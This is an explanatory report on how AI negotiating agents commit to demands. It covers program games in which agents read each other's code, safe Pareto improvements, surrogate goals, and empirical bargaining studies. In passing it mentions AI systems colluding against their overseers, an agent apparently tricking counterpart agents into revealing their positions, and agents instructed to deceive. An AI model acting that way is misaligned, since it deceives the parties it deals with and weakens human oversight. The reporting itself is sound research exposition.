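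One of the layer's rules forbids an agent from making its offer worse for itself two turns in a row without giving a reason. A stricter version could forbid all concessions, and both sides would know this because they share the rules. But the experiments didn't test whether an agent could prove a commitment to a suspicious counterpart. Whoever runs the layer could also still change the rules.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to make commitments in simulated games. Each agent announces its next action, sees what the others have announced, and decides whether to commit. If all of them commit, the environment carries out the plan; otherwise everyone acts freely. Agents trained this way earned more than agents trained with several other methods. But the simulation enforces the commitments, so the agents never have to prove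 that they are bound. Zhu and colleagues chose this design partly because making agents reveal their source code may be impractical.

Lin and colleagues let agents see each other's code, using language models to read an opponent's program and write a response to it. The method worked in several coordination games and a simulated food-gathering task, which shows that a language model can make practical use of another agent's code even though it only approximates what the code will do. But the agents had every reason to cooperate, and the researchers supplied the code, so nobody had to check that the agents were running the code they showed.

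### Commitments that rest on a mistake

A seller who could prove all four claims could no longer correct an error. She might have misjudged what the buyer would pay, typed the wrong number, or received a better offer elsewhere since setting her floor. Proof also cannot help if she demands more than the buyer can pay. In Liu's tests, a rule-based agent that never conceded reached a deal in only 3 per cent of negotiations, because its scripted counterparts walked away after repeated demands far above their limits.

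Suppose the buyer's agent is flexible. An irrevocable floor of €84 then earns the seller €24 if the buyer can pay that much and nothing if he can't. A flexible agent would earn her €20 either way, so the commitment is worthwhile only if the chance that the floor is too high is below one in six.

She could allow for mistakes by including exceptions, such as one that drops the floor if the printer is damaged. Both sides would have to be able to check the condition, and neither should be able to cause it. If the floor lapsed whenever the buyer claimed that he couldn't afford €84, he would always claim it.

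She could also let the commitment expire. If the two sides would then split the surplus equally, the buyer can take 0.4 of it now or wait for half of what is left. If the surplus shrinks by a tenth each week, he gains by waiting when the commitment has less than about 15 days to run. Her floor therefore has to last longer than that, and she can't correct a wrong price until it expires. If the surplus shrinks by a fifth each week, just over a week is enough.

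## What happens when agents can read and answer each other's code?

A conditional commitment depends on what the other side has committed to, whereas one that expires after two weeks depends only on the date. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) notes that countries could make conditional commitments about climate policy by writing bills that bind them only if other countries' bills contain certain terms. Programs that read each other's code could do the same within seconds. Such programs can still reach an impasse, even though each could check for a clash and try to avoid it, and even if both sides know that the code they read is the code that is running.

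### Fixed demands survive transparency

In a program game, each principal submits a program that reads the other program's code and then chooses an action. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither principal could do better by changing only its own program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the wider field open-source game theory.

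Suppose the seller and the buyer of the printer play a simple program game. Each program names a share of the €40 surplus for its side. If the two shares add up to no more than €40, each side gets its share. Otherwise there is no sale.

The seller submits a program that always demands 0.6, and the buyer submits one that always demands 0.4. Neither program reads the other's code. The buyer can't get more than 0.4 against the seller's program, however clever his own program is, and the seller likewise can't get more than 0.6. The two programs are therefore in equilibrium, and the seller's fixed demand is as effective as it would be if programs couldn't read each other's code.

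Two programs that both demand everything are also an equilibrium. Both principals get nothing, but neither can do better by changing only its own program, because the other will still demand everything. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that any pair of fixed actions that is an equilibrium when programs see nothing remains one at every level of transparency, up to full transparency.

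### Programs that recognise their copies

Economists and computer scientists became interested in program games because of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In 1984, Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program defects, so neither has a reason to switch.

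In the printer example, such a program would demand half the surplus from an exact copy of itself and all of it from any other program. Two copies would split the surplus equally, and a principal who submitted a different program would get nothing.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, checking for copies makes cooperation possible where it would otherwise fail. It achieves much less here, because two programs that demand 0.5 are already an equilibrium. The check can also prevent a sale. If the buyer's programmer has renamed a variable or added a comment, the two programs are no longer identical, so both demand everything.

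Different ideas of fairness have the same effect. Suppose the seller thinks she should get 0.6 of the €40, and her program demands that share from any program with a matching rule that leaves the buyer 0.4. The buyer's program instead contains a rule for an equal split. Each program finds the wrong rule in the other and demands everything, so the principals lose all €40 over a €4 disagreement. Strict copy-checkers would fail even if each side considered 0.45 its fair share, because they compare the programs' text, not their demands.

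### Programs that predict each other

A less fragile program would respond to what the other program will do. The seller might submit a program that demands 0.5 if the buyer's program will demand no more than 0.5, and demands everything otherwise. To predict the buyer's demand, the seller's program could run the buyer's program with the seller's code as input. But if the buyer's program works the same way, it has to run the seller's program first, which has to run the buyer's, and so on without end.

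Caspar Oesterheld showed in 2019 how programs can break this loop. At each step, the program has a small chance of cooperating without running the simulation. If that chance is 5 per cent, the chain ends after 20 runs on average. In the printer game, the last program in the chain demands 0.5, so the program simulating it also demands 0.5, and so on back to the start.

Programs can also search for mathematical proofs about each other. Critch and colleagues study a program called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which searches all proofs up to k characters long and cooperates only if it finds one showing that its opponent will cooperate. The printer version demands everything unless it can prove that the other program will demand no more than 0.5.

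Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though the reasoning looks circular because each program cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. They can find these proofs because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Löb showed that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself.

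If there is a short enough proof that both copies cooperate, both searches will find it and both programs will cooperate. The programs' formal system can prove this conditional from their code alone. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that both copies cooperate, and each program finds that proof. The argument depends only on the code, not on the payoffs, so it also works for the printer.

CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", cooperates by default but does worse than DUPOC. When CUPOD meets a copy of itself, the same argument applies to the statement "both copies defect", so both defect. When DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Critch and colleagues had left that pairing as an open problem, which Duclaux and colleagues solved for one proof system.

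CUPOD's behavior also depends on its search limit, k. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates if k is 10, because no proof of the defection is that short, but if k is a billion, it finds the proof and defects. For some pairs of programs, nobody yet knows the outcome, because it depends on the length of the shortest proof that another program's search has failed. A principal who submits such a program may therefore be unable to predict what it will do, even though she has its complete code. These searches are also far too slow to run in practice, so researchers work out the results by proving theorems about the programs.

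Prediction removes the sensitivity to wording, but the two sides can still disagree about what is fair. Suppose the seller's program demands 0.6 if it can prove that the buyer's program will demand no more than 0.4, and the buyer's program demands 0.5 if it can prove that the seller's will demand no more than 0.5. Otherwise, each demands everything. The seller's program never demands less than 0.6, so the buyer's program can't find the proof it needs and demands everything. The seller's program then can't find its proof either, so it also demands everything and there is no sale.

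### Too many equilibria

A folk theorem is a result showing that almost any outcome can be an equilibrium. Lin and colleagues give the version for program games. Programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. In the printer game, either player can leave the other with nothing by demanding everything, so every possible division qualifies.

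Letting programs read each other's code adds many wasteful equilibria to the printer game, as well as good ones. Suppose each program demands 0.3 of the surplus from a copy of itself and all of it from any other program. The principals lose 40 per cent of the surplus, but neither can gain by changing her program, because the other program would then demand everything and leave her with nothing. With fixed demands this would not be an equilibrium, since either side could raise its demand to 0.7.

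The theorem also does not show how two principals would choose programs from the same equilibrium. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate the problem with two assistants that have to agree on a meeting time, and the same problem can arise with the printer. Suppose the seller expects the buyer to submit a program that demands 0.6 but gives way to any program whose entire code is "always demand 0.6". This program would be sensible for him because it asks for a lot but avoids a clash with an opponent that won't back down. Her best response is then to submit "always demand 0.6".

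If she is wrong and the buyer has also submitted "always demand 0.6", she gets nothing, whereas demanding 0.4 would have guaranteed her 0.4. The stubborn program is therefore her best choice if she thinks the buyer's program is more than two-thirds likely to give way. If he thinks the same about hers, both submit the stubborn program and there is no sale. Each made the best choice given what they believed, which DiGiovanni and colleagues call a subjective equilibrium. The programs' ability to read each other perfectly didn't prevent this, because the principals had to choose them before that reading took place.

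An obvious remedy is a clause that withdraws the demand if the other side has made an incompatible one. Principals may not want this, according to the research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group that studies conflict between AI systems. If the buyer can see that the seller's program will back down, he has a reason to make a high demand, so she may keep her demand unconditional. The same incentive drives commitment races.

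### How much the programs have to see

An agent will often have only partial information about the other's code, such as which company's model it uses or how it behaved in a test. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a list of the programs it might be facing, with a probability for each. They prove that transparency makes no difference if each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other side sees. Suppose a buyer and a seller can only test each other's programs on sample messages, and each can make their own program behave differently in the real talks. Neither program can then base its actions on what the other will really do, so the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game.

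They also calculated how eight programs do against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 2 points each for mutual cooperation and none for mutual defection. Under full transparency, they found three kinds of equilibrium. Both players always cooperate in the first and always defect in the second. In the third, players choose at random among three programs, cooperate with each other 61 per cent of the time and get 1.5 points on average. The researchers then simulated populations in which successful programs become more common. With the eight programs, every population they tried ended up cooperating fully. With a set of ten, 97.5 per cent of populations did.

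When programs could see less of each other's code, cooperation was harder to sustain and evolved less often, apart from a few narrow exceptions at low transparency. This is good evidence that transparency helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The result doesn't show which split two bargainers would settle on, because that game has no surplus to divide. Cooperation also isn't always welcome, and Duclaux and colleagues are mainly worried about AI systems that collude against the people overseeing them.

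### Language models as readers and writers of code

Language models may be able to judge what a program will do by reading it, though they can't search through every proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this with 239 programs that people wrote for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was still 84 per cent after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by name. Models made more mistakes with programs that choose partly at random.

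These are 2025 models, and newer ones may read code better. But the task was easier than a negotiator's, because the opponent always behaved the same way. A negotiator has to predict how another program will respond to the negotiator's own code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents built on the Kimi-K2 model write programs to play against each other. The agents could see the program their opponent had used in the previous round and rewrite their own. The researchers told one group only to maximise its score, a cooperative group to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a deceptive group to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents. All three groups did best against the cooperative agents, which lost only a few points to the others.

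The programs used the opponent's code most in the first round. After that, the agents mostly studied how their opponent had played and adapted their own programs between rounds. Only 10 per cent of the later programs did not react to the opponent's previous program. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and came to resemble tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Simulated evolution favoured either cooperative or deceptive agents, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can harm each other by taking coins of the wrong colour, the pure score-maximisers always took over.

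Neither game required the agents to agree on one of several efficient deals that they ranked differently, so the experiments don't show whether language models would avoid an impasse over a price.

### Disclosing a secret on condition

A seller whose code shows a floor of €84 can still keep her reservation value of €60 secret. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under broad conditions, when each side knows only its own value, no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy. Each side has a reason to misstate its value, so some of these sales fail.

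If the seller reveals the €60 minimum unconditionally, the buyer can offer just €60. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, propose that a program should reveal its secret only to a program committed to revealing its own and using both in an agreed way. The seller's program might disclose the €60 only if the buyer's program will disclose his limit and accept the price halfway between them. If the buyer's program meets these conditions, the programs share the limits of €60 and €100 and settle on €80. Otherwise, the seller's program keeps its minimum secret and makes a tough demand.

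The condition can matter even when a party would otherwise benefit from being honest. In one example, a country with a strong army could avoid a war by letting its rival inspect the army. But the inspectors would also learn where the country is vulnerable, and the rival could attack there. The country therefore refuses, and the war goes ahead. It could safely admit the inspectors if the rival had first committed not to use what they learned.

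DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for this setting too, so efficient outcomes are possible even with private information. The theorem requires that each side can prove its secret. A seller could show a dealer's written offer of €60, but she would find it harder to prove how much she likes the printer. Both sides must still choose the same rule for setting the price. A seller who wants a rule other than the halfway price would reveal nothing to this buyer. DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an upper limit on what agents could achieve, and think current systems lack the abilities it requires.

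### Keeping the demand but softening the conflict

If the two sides can't agree on a fair split, they may still agree to make their dispute less harmful. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed this idea in 2022 as the "safe Pareto improvement", a change to how both agents play that leaves neither worse off, whatever they would have done by default. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning it as the war would. Both avoid the fighting, and neither gives up bargaining power.

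The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two ways for AI systems to do something similar. They could simulate a conflict and honour the result, or one of them could adopt a surrogate goal, a new concern whose only purpose is to attract threats. Suppose a firm's agent treats the destruction of a worthless digital token as seriously as damage to the firm's reputation. An extortionist can then threaten the token instead, with the same prospect of being paid. If the firm refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the firm loses only the token. The agent has to care very slightly more about the token than about the firm's reputation, so that the token is the more attractive target.

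DiGiovanni and colleagues build safe Pareto improvements into programs as a renegotiation clause. A program with the clause first checks whether the other program has one. If the other program doesn't, it plays as it would have without the clause. If both have one, each works out what outcome they would have reached without their clauses. If that outcome is wasteful, each program proposes a better one. They carry out the proposed outcome if their proposals match, and the original outcome if they don't.

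The clause therefore makes no difference unless both sides agree on an improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a principal never expects to lose by adding some version of it, as long as she is sure that other programs won't treat hers more harshly just because it has the clause.

But the principals could now disagree about the improvement. After a clash, the seller might propose a price of €82 and the buyer €78, which brings back the original problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program name a set of outcomes it would accept. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap.

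### What the clause guarantees

A principal has to decide which outcomes to accept after a clash. Suppose only two splits are possible: 0.6 for the seller and 0.4 for the buyer, or the reverse. If each program demands 0.6 for its own side, both sides get nothing without a clause for handling the clash.

The seller can safely accept any outcome that gives the buyer exactly 0.4 and herself at least 0.4. The buyer gains nothing by holding out for such an outcome, because he could have had 0.4 by conceding. The buyer can likewise safely accept any outcome that gives the seller exactly 0.4 and himself at least 0.4. The only outcome that meets both conditions gives each side 0.4, or €16.

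The programs can reach this point with a lottery. The printer has a 40 per cent chance of selling for €84, a 40 per cent chance of selling for €76, and a 20 per cent chance of not selling. On average, each side gains €16 and a fifth of the surplus is lost, which is still better than losing all of it in an impasse.

The 0.4 is each player's lowest payoff across all efficient outcomes, those that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, principals are always willing to use programs that guarantee them at least this payoff. The theorem requires that agents can fine-tune their actions or use lotteries like the one above, because otherwise there may be no outcome that gives both sides the guaranteed amount.

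Adding 0.4 each to the seller's set gives the buyer no reason to remove outcomes that give her 0.6 from his own set. He would have a reason to remove them if her program also accepted an equal split of 0.5 each. Her set has to depend on his, because adding 0.4 each could leave her 0.1 worse off if the two programs would otherwise have settled on 0.5 for her and 0.35 for him. Her program should therefore add it only against programs where it wouldn't make her worse off.

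In the ordinary printer game, any split is possible. One efficient outcome gives the seller everything and the buyer nothing, and another does the reverse. Each player's lowest payoff in an efficient outcome is therefore zero, which is also what they get from an impasse, so the clause guarantees neither of them any gain.

| Possible outcomes | Each side's payoff from a clash without the clause | Guaranteed payoff with the clause |
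|---|---|---|
| Only 0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6 | €0 | €16 |
| Any price from €70 to €90 | €0 | €10 |
| Any price from €60 to €100 | €0 | €0 |
| Any price from €60 to €100, but a clash leads to a lawsuit costing each side €30 | −€30 | €0 |

The guarantee thus depends on how badly a party can do in an efficient deal and how much worse a clash would be. A marketplace could raise the guarantee by ruling out extreme prices. The guarantee helps most when conflict is worse than complete surrender, as it may be in a war. It may help little when two programs haggle over a printer, because the worst result there is usually no sale.

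Repeating the procedure does not necessarily help. In the case with only two splits, each side has secured 0.4 of the surplus and 0.2 is left over. The programs could renegotiate again, and even commit to making some progress in every round. But if each principal expects the other to offer almost all of the remainder by the final round, each offers only a little at a time, and both end up with barely more than 0.4. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, in bargaining games like this one, for any number of rounds there are beliefs that lead to such a result.

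### Does a softer conflict invite higher demands?

Principals may demand more when they lose less from a clash, just as people may take more risks when they are insured. The earlier game, in which principals choose between flexible agents and agents hard-coded to demand 0.6, shows how large this effect could be. Suppose every hard-coded agent now has a clause that gives both sides a fallback share if their demands clash. The following figures come from extending the arithmetic of that game.

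| Fallback share for each side | Agents hard-coded in equilibrium | Chance of a clash | Each principal's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no clause) | 20% | 4% | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 11% | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 25% | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |

If the share of hard-coded agents stayed at 20 per cent, a fallback of 0.4 when two of them clash would raise each principal's expected share from 0.48 to almost 0.50. But with that fallback, a clash is no worse than conceding, and hard-coding still brings 0.6 instead of 0.5 against a flexible agent. Every principal therefore hard-codes and ends up with 0.4. The clause never hurts anyone once the demands are in place, but principals who expect it choose demands that leave them all worse off.

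This is less of a problem when principals often misjudge each other or when a clash would be disastrous. If two principals both hard-code 0.6 by mistake, each gets 0.4 with the clause and nothing without it. If a clash meant war, even a rare mistake would do so much harm that it might be worth accepting more frequent softened conflicts.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has two possible answers to the danger of higher demands. One is to accept the clause only from agents that would demand the same amount if their counterpart had no clause, a property the Center calls participation independence. Anyone who can read a program's code can check whether its demand depends on the counterpart's clause. But a program that always demands 0.6 passes this test, even if its principal chose 0.6 only because she expected others to have the clause.

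The stricter test, foreknowledge independence, is whether the agent would have made the same demand if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. An agent that demands 0.6 from everyone fails if it would have demanded only 0.5 without the prospect of a softer conflict. All the additional hard-coded agents in the table would fail. Whether an agent passes depends on its principal's reasons, which her code doesn't record. She could post a hash of her demand before anyone has proposed a clause, which would at least show that the clause didn't influence it. The Center has not settled whether the stricter test is necessary or how agents would apply it.

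### Other objections

Agents that refuse to use the clause might also make the higher demands. Such an agent might see that the seller's program has the clause, take this as a sign that she dislikes conflict, and bargain harder. The theorem assumes that this won't happen. The assumption seems reasonable if agents read each other's programs closely, because her program treats an agent without the clause exactly as it did before she added the clause. It is less convincing if they go by rough signs, such as whether the other side uses safe Pareto improvements. An agent may prefer rough signs, because basing its demands on the details of another program could let that program manipulate it.

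The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé all worked when they published the theorem, has also found a flaw in their construction. The program offers its guaranteed fallback to any opponent that uses the same kind of renegotiation, so an opponent can make more aggressive proposals during the renegotiation and still receive the fallback if those proposals fail. The Center thinks the programs could avoid this by offering the fallback only to opponents that haven't become more aggressive, but it hasn't yet confirmed that the proof still works.

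Oesterheld sees a more basic gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements. Showing that a strategy improves on the default doesn't show that an agent should choose it over some entirely different strategy. A seller whose program demands 0.6 might do better with the clause than without it, and better still by demanding 0.5. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap by showing that principals would want to add the clause to any program they might be considering, not just to a particular default.

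All of this requires programs to verify how each other would have acted in other circumstances. Otherwise, the buyer can't tell whether the seller's program demands the same from opponents without the clause. Surrogate goals might require less verification, since the other side could perhaps check only that an agent has adopted the goal and now makes all the decisions. The theorem also assumes that both principals choose their programs independently. The Center reports that, in unpublished work, the main argument didn't seem to need this assumption, but it hasn't checked the case where one side commits first.

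Timing also matters in practice, because a hard-coded agent that can neither concede nor change its code can't add the clause after its principal has sent it out. Developers might rule out the option by accident. For instance, forbidding an AI system to change its goals under any circumstances would also forbid a surrogate goal. The Center therefore plans to test whether current language models recommend irreversible commitments without considering such alternatives. So far, it has found that the models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with a good deal of background material.

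## Does a hard line pay when AI agents negotiate?

Researchers have studied AI agents bargaining in a tournament, a small real market and laboratory games. Most of these agents could concede, so the results mainly concern tough instructions and tough offers. In theory, a negotiator whose commitment is visible gains when opponents yield and loses when it meets another committed negotiator. The studies support the predicted gain better than the predicted loss.

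### Firm and friendly prompts in a tournament

The largest study is the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues. Every agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the agents differed only in the prompts participants wrote. In the preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated an employment contract, a rental contract and the price of a used chair. Each agent in the final met every other agent in both roles, so it negotiated each exercise 392 times.

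The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt for dominance and for warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs. One researcher also rated a fifth of the prompts, and these ratings agreed well with the model's (0.76 for dominance and 0.78 for warmth, where 1 is perfect agreement).

In the price negotiations, dominant agents claimed more value, even with failed talks counted as zero. In the contract negotiations, they earned more points when they reached a deal, but not significantly more overall. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant overall gain to impasses. Dominant agents had longer conversations and expressed less gratitude, and long conversations tended to end without a deal. Warm agents earned more overall because they closed more deals, although in the contract negotiations they earned fewer points per deal.

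The payoffs show why closing deals mattered so much. The fourth row of the table is calculated from the published averages.

| | Chair | Employment | Rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks that ended in a deal | 68% | 69% | 63% |
| Lowest and highest agent | 40% and 86% | 44% and 84% | 39% and 87% |
| Average payoff, including impasses | $27.64 | 1,634 points | 1,900 points |
| Average payoff from a deal | about $41 | about 2,140 points | about 2,720 points |
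| Payoff from an impasse | $0 | 500 points | 500 points |

In the employment negotiations, the agents' deal rates had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. If deal terms stayed the same, a difference of that size would be worth about 115 points, but the agents' average scores had a standard deviation of only 93 points. The agents that closed more deals must therefore have tended to accept worse terms, but they lost less by doing so than they gained by avoiding impasses.

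For the chair, the averages imply a surplus of about $81. Suppose an agent reached a deal in 68 per cent of its talks and took half the surplus each time. If a tougher prompt reduced its deal rate to 58 per cent, it would need to take 59 per cent of the surplus to earn the same average. The agent that claimed the most averaged $49.13, so even if it had the highest deal rate, it took at least 70 per cent of the surplus in a typical deal.

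Firmness is only one way to get such a result. Inject+Voss, the agent that tricked others into revealing their positions, was among the best at claiming value. Whenever a counterpart proposed worse terms than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept them. The counterparts, which were also AI agents, rated how they felt about the negotiation, and Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12 per cent. The agent that earned the most points in the contract negotiations was instead prompted to prepare thoroughly and hide its reasoning, and its counterparts gave it the second-highest ratings in the competition.

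Participants saw how their agents had performed in the preliminary round before they wrote their final prompts. On average, the 157 who entered both rounds made their prompts more dominant and less warm, even though warmth was associated with better results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure may have caused this. The same pressure could lead principals to take a harder line than is good for them.

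These results are correlational because the researchers didn't assign dominance at random, and people who wrote dominant prompts may also have written them better or worse in other respects. Dominance is also different from commitment. A prompt could score high on dominance by telling an agent to open with an extreme offer and mention its alternatives, even if the agent was free to concede, while a hard-coded agent that politely kept repeating €84 might score low.

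The main regressions also relate an agent's results only to its own scores, not its counterpart's, so they don't show whether talks between two dominant agents fail especially often. Theory would predict that they do if dominance worked like commitment. Researchers could check this in the transcripts, since every agent negotiated with every other.

### Telling an agent to bargain hard

In Project Deal, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect, but the estimates do not rule out a moderate one. Anthropic had Claude judge from interviews which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. Items from aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell. The reported p-value of 0.43 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 8 points less likely to 18 points more likely. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more on average, with an interval from about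 $3 less to $4.50 more. The average price was about $20, so an aggressive agent could have saved its buyer a tenth of the price without the study detecting it.

The choice of model had a clearer effect. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two versions, participants were equally likely to get Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. Participants with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65 in one version, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

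A hard-liner normally gets better prices at the risk of losing deals, but Opus got better prices and closed more deals. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports a similar pattern in more than 5,000 games between agents built on over 30 models. More capable models increased the joint gain and took more from weaker opponents, though giving a model more time to reason didn't reliably help. A good price is therefore weak evidence that an agent took a hard line.

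Other evidence suggests that instructions can matter more than they did in Project Deal. Anthropic notes that its results are in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's characteristics and prompting strategies affected how well their agents did. Aggression may have had little chance to work in Project Deal because the participants were colleagues, some of whom wanted to seem nice, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive. Sellers also gave minimum prices in their interviews, which may have restrained a friendly agent as much as an aggressive one.

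### Tough offers without a commitment

An agent can make aggressive offers and still be easy to bargain with. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with language models and purpose-built "Bayesian" agents, which update their estimates of what the others want after every offer. The players traded coloured chips in groups of three. Everyone valued a green chip at 50 cents, but each player privately valued the other colours at between 10 cents and $1. They took turns proposing trades, nine in all, and either of the other two players could accept.

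A Bayesian agent chooses the proposal with the highest expected gain, which is the gain from the trade multiplied by the chance that someone accepts it. Suppose it values a blue chip at 20 cents and knows only the range of the others' values. If it asks for 35 cents, it finds a buyer 92 per cent of the time and expects to gain about 14 cents. If it asks for 65 cents, it finds a buyer only 62 per cent of the time but expects to gain 28 cents, so a good strategy includes making offers that are often refused.

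If both of the others refuse, the agent concludes that neither values the chip at more than 65 cents. Its best price then falls to about 45 cents, assuming it has learnt nothing else in the meantime. An inflexible type would still be asking for 65. (The example ignores the fact that players had to pay in whole chips.)

The Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80 per cent of the highest possible joint gain. People and GPT-4o achieved 54 to 69 per cent, depending on the number of colours, and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42 to 45 per cent. The language models tended to give away more chips than they asked for, sometimes at a loss.

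Aggressive proposals succeeded here, but only among agents that accept any trade that benefits them. None of the Bayesian agents refused a profitable offer for being unfair or to seem tough. A proposer whose offer was refused also usually got another turn. The group as a whole did well because tough offers delayed trades but did not prevent most of them.

Qian and colleagues gave people, language models and Bayesian agents the same starting positions, but people played only against people, and each agent played only against copies of itself. Their results therefore don't show how much a Bayesian agent would take from a language model, or how often people would refuse its offers. A hard-coded agent could also easily exploit a Bayesian agent, which would accept even a cent of gain. Both language models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less generous.

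Qian and colleagues suggest that people may bargain harder once they learn that language models concede readily. Principals might also configure their agents to bargain harder.

### Conceding at the last moment

Computer scientists have long run tournaments between negotiating programs without language models, including the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition since 2010. HardHeaded, which won in 2011, conceded very slowly until shortly before the deadline. Designers call this pattern "Boulware", after a General Electric executive known for making one offer to the unions and sticking to it. Most such programs do eventually concede, which makes a large difference when two of them meet.

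Suppose a program demands a share 1 − t^k of the surplus, where t is the fraction of the available time that has passed. With k = 1, it concedes steadily. With k = 5, it still demands 97 per cent halfway through and makes most of its concessions near the end. A third program always demands 60 per cent. Two programs reach a deal as soon as their demands are compatible, and the surplus shrinks to half its value by the deadline. The table shows what each row's program earns against each column's.

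| | Against steady | Against late | Against fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concedes steadily | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Concedes late | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Fixed demand of 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0 |

If only the steady and late programs were available, every principal would choose the late one, because it earns more against both. Each would then get 0.27 instead of the 0.35 that two steady programs earn. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Delay leaves everyone worse off, though all the talks still end in agreement. Adding the fixed demand restores the incentives of Chicken, because it earns more than the late program against an opponent that concedes late, but nothing against a copy of itself.

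No program in the table is best against every opponent, so a tournament's ranking depends on which programs enter. With equal numbers of all three, the late program averages 0.31, the steady one 0.25 and the fixed one 0.24. If nearly all opponents concede late, the fixed program comes first. HardHeaded's victory therefore shows that conceding late worked against the 2011 field, but another program could have won against a field made up mostly of HardHeaded copies.

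A program can also concede so late that the result is the same as if it were hard-coded. With k = 50, two programs reach compatible demands only after 98.6 per cent of the time has passed, which leaves 50 seconds in talks that last an hour. If a reply takes a minute, the talks end without a deal, even though both programs were set to concede.

### When people face a firm AI

People may refuse an unequal offer even when refusing costs them money, which makes a hard line riskier. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, tested this with 78 participants at the University of Osaka. A third bargained with each other, and the rest with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each participant played ten rounds, with 100 points to divide per round.

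The first player proposes a split of 100 points. If the second player refuses, he makes a counter-offer, and if the first player refuses that, she makes a final offer. Each refusal cuts the value of the first player's points by 40 per cent and the second's by 60 per cent. Two players who cared only about points would agree at once. In the last stage, the first player could claim all 100 points, which would be worth 60 to her one stage earlier, so the second would have to offer her 60 and keep 40. Those 40 points would be worth only 16 to him at the start, so she would offer him 16.

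When GPT-5.4 went first, it offered 40 points and asked for 60 in 253 of 260 rounds. No rule required this, but the people who faced it met the same opening demand almost every time, as they would have with a hard-coded agent.

Participants accepted 86 per cent of the AI's offers below 50 points, almost the same rate as for such offers from people (85 per cent). Refusing 40 points could not have earned them more, since even all 100 points in the next stage would have been worth only 40 to them. In a third version of the experiment, where the points an AI earned could go to a human participant, the acceptance rate rose to 98 per cent.

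In the game between principals, a demand of 0.6 is worth more on average than an equal split of 0.5 if more than 83 per cent of opponents accept it. The demand would be worth 0.52 at 86 per cent acceptance, a very small gain, and 0.59 at 98 per cent. Both figures are calculated as if a refusal ended the talks, although players in this experiment could still reach a deal afterwards.

Commercial negotiators earn money for someone, so the third version resembles them more closely. But its participants knew only that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings, and the researchers didn't explicitly say that another participant could benefit. Some may have misunderstood and accepted low offers for their own sake. Customers may also care less about a company's profits than students do about a fellow participant's payment.

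People's opening offers averaged 38 points to GPT-5.4 and 42 to another person. Making the AI's earnings available to a human did not significantly raise the offers to the AI. An AI negotiator may therefore face harder opening demands than a human would, even if people accept its demands just as often.

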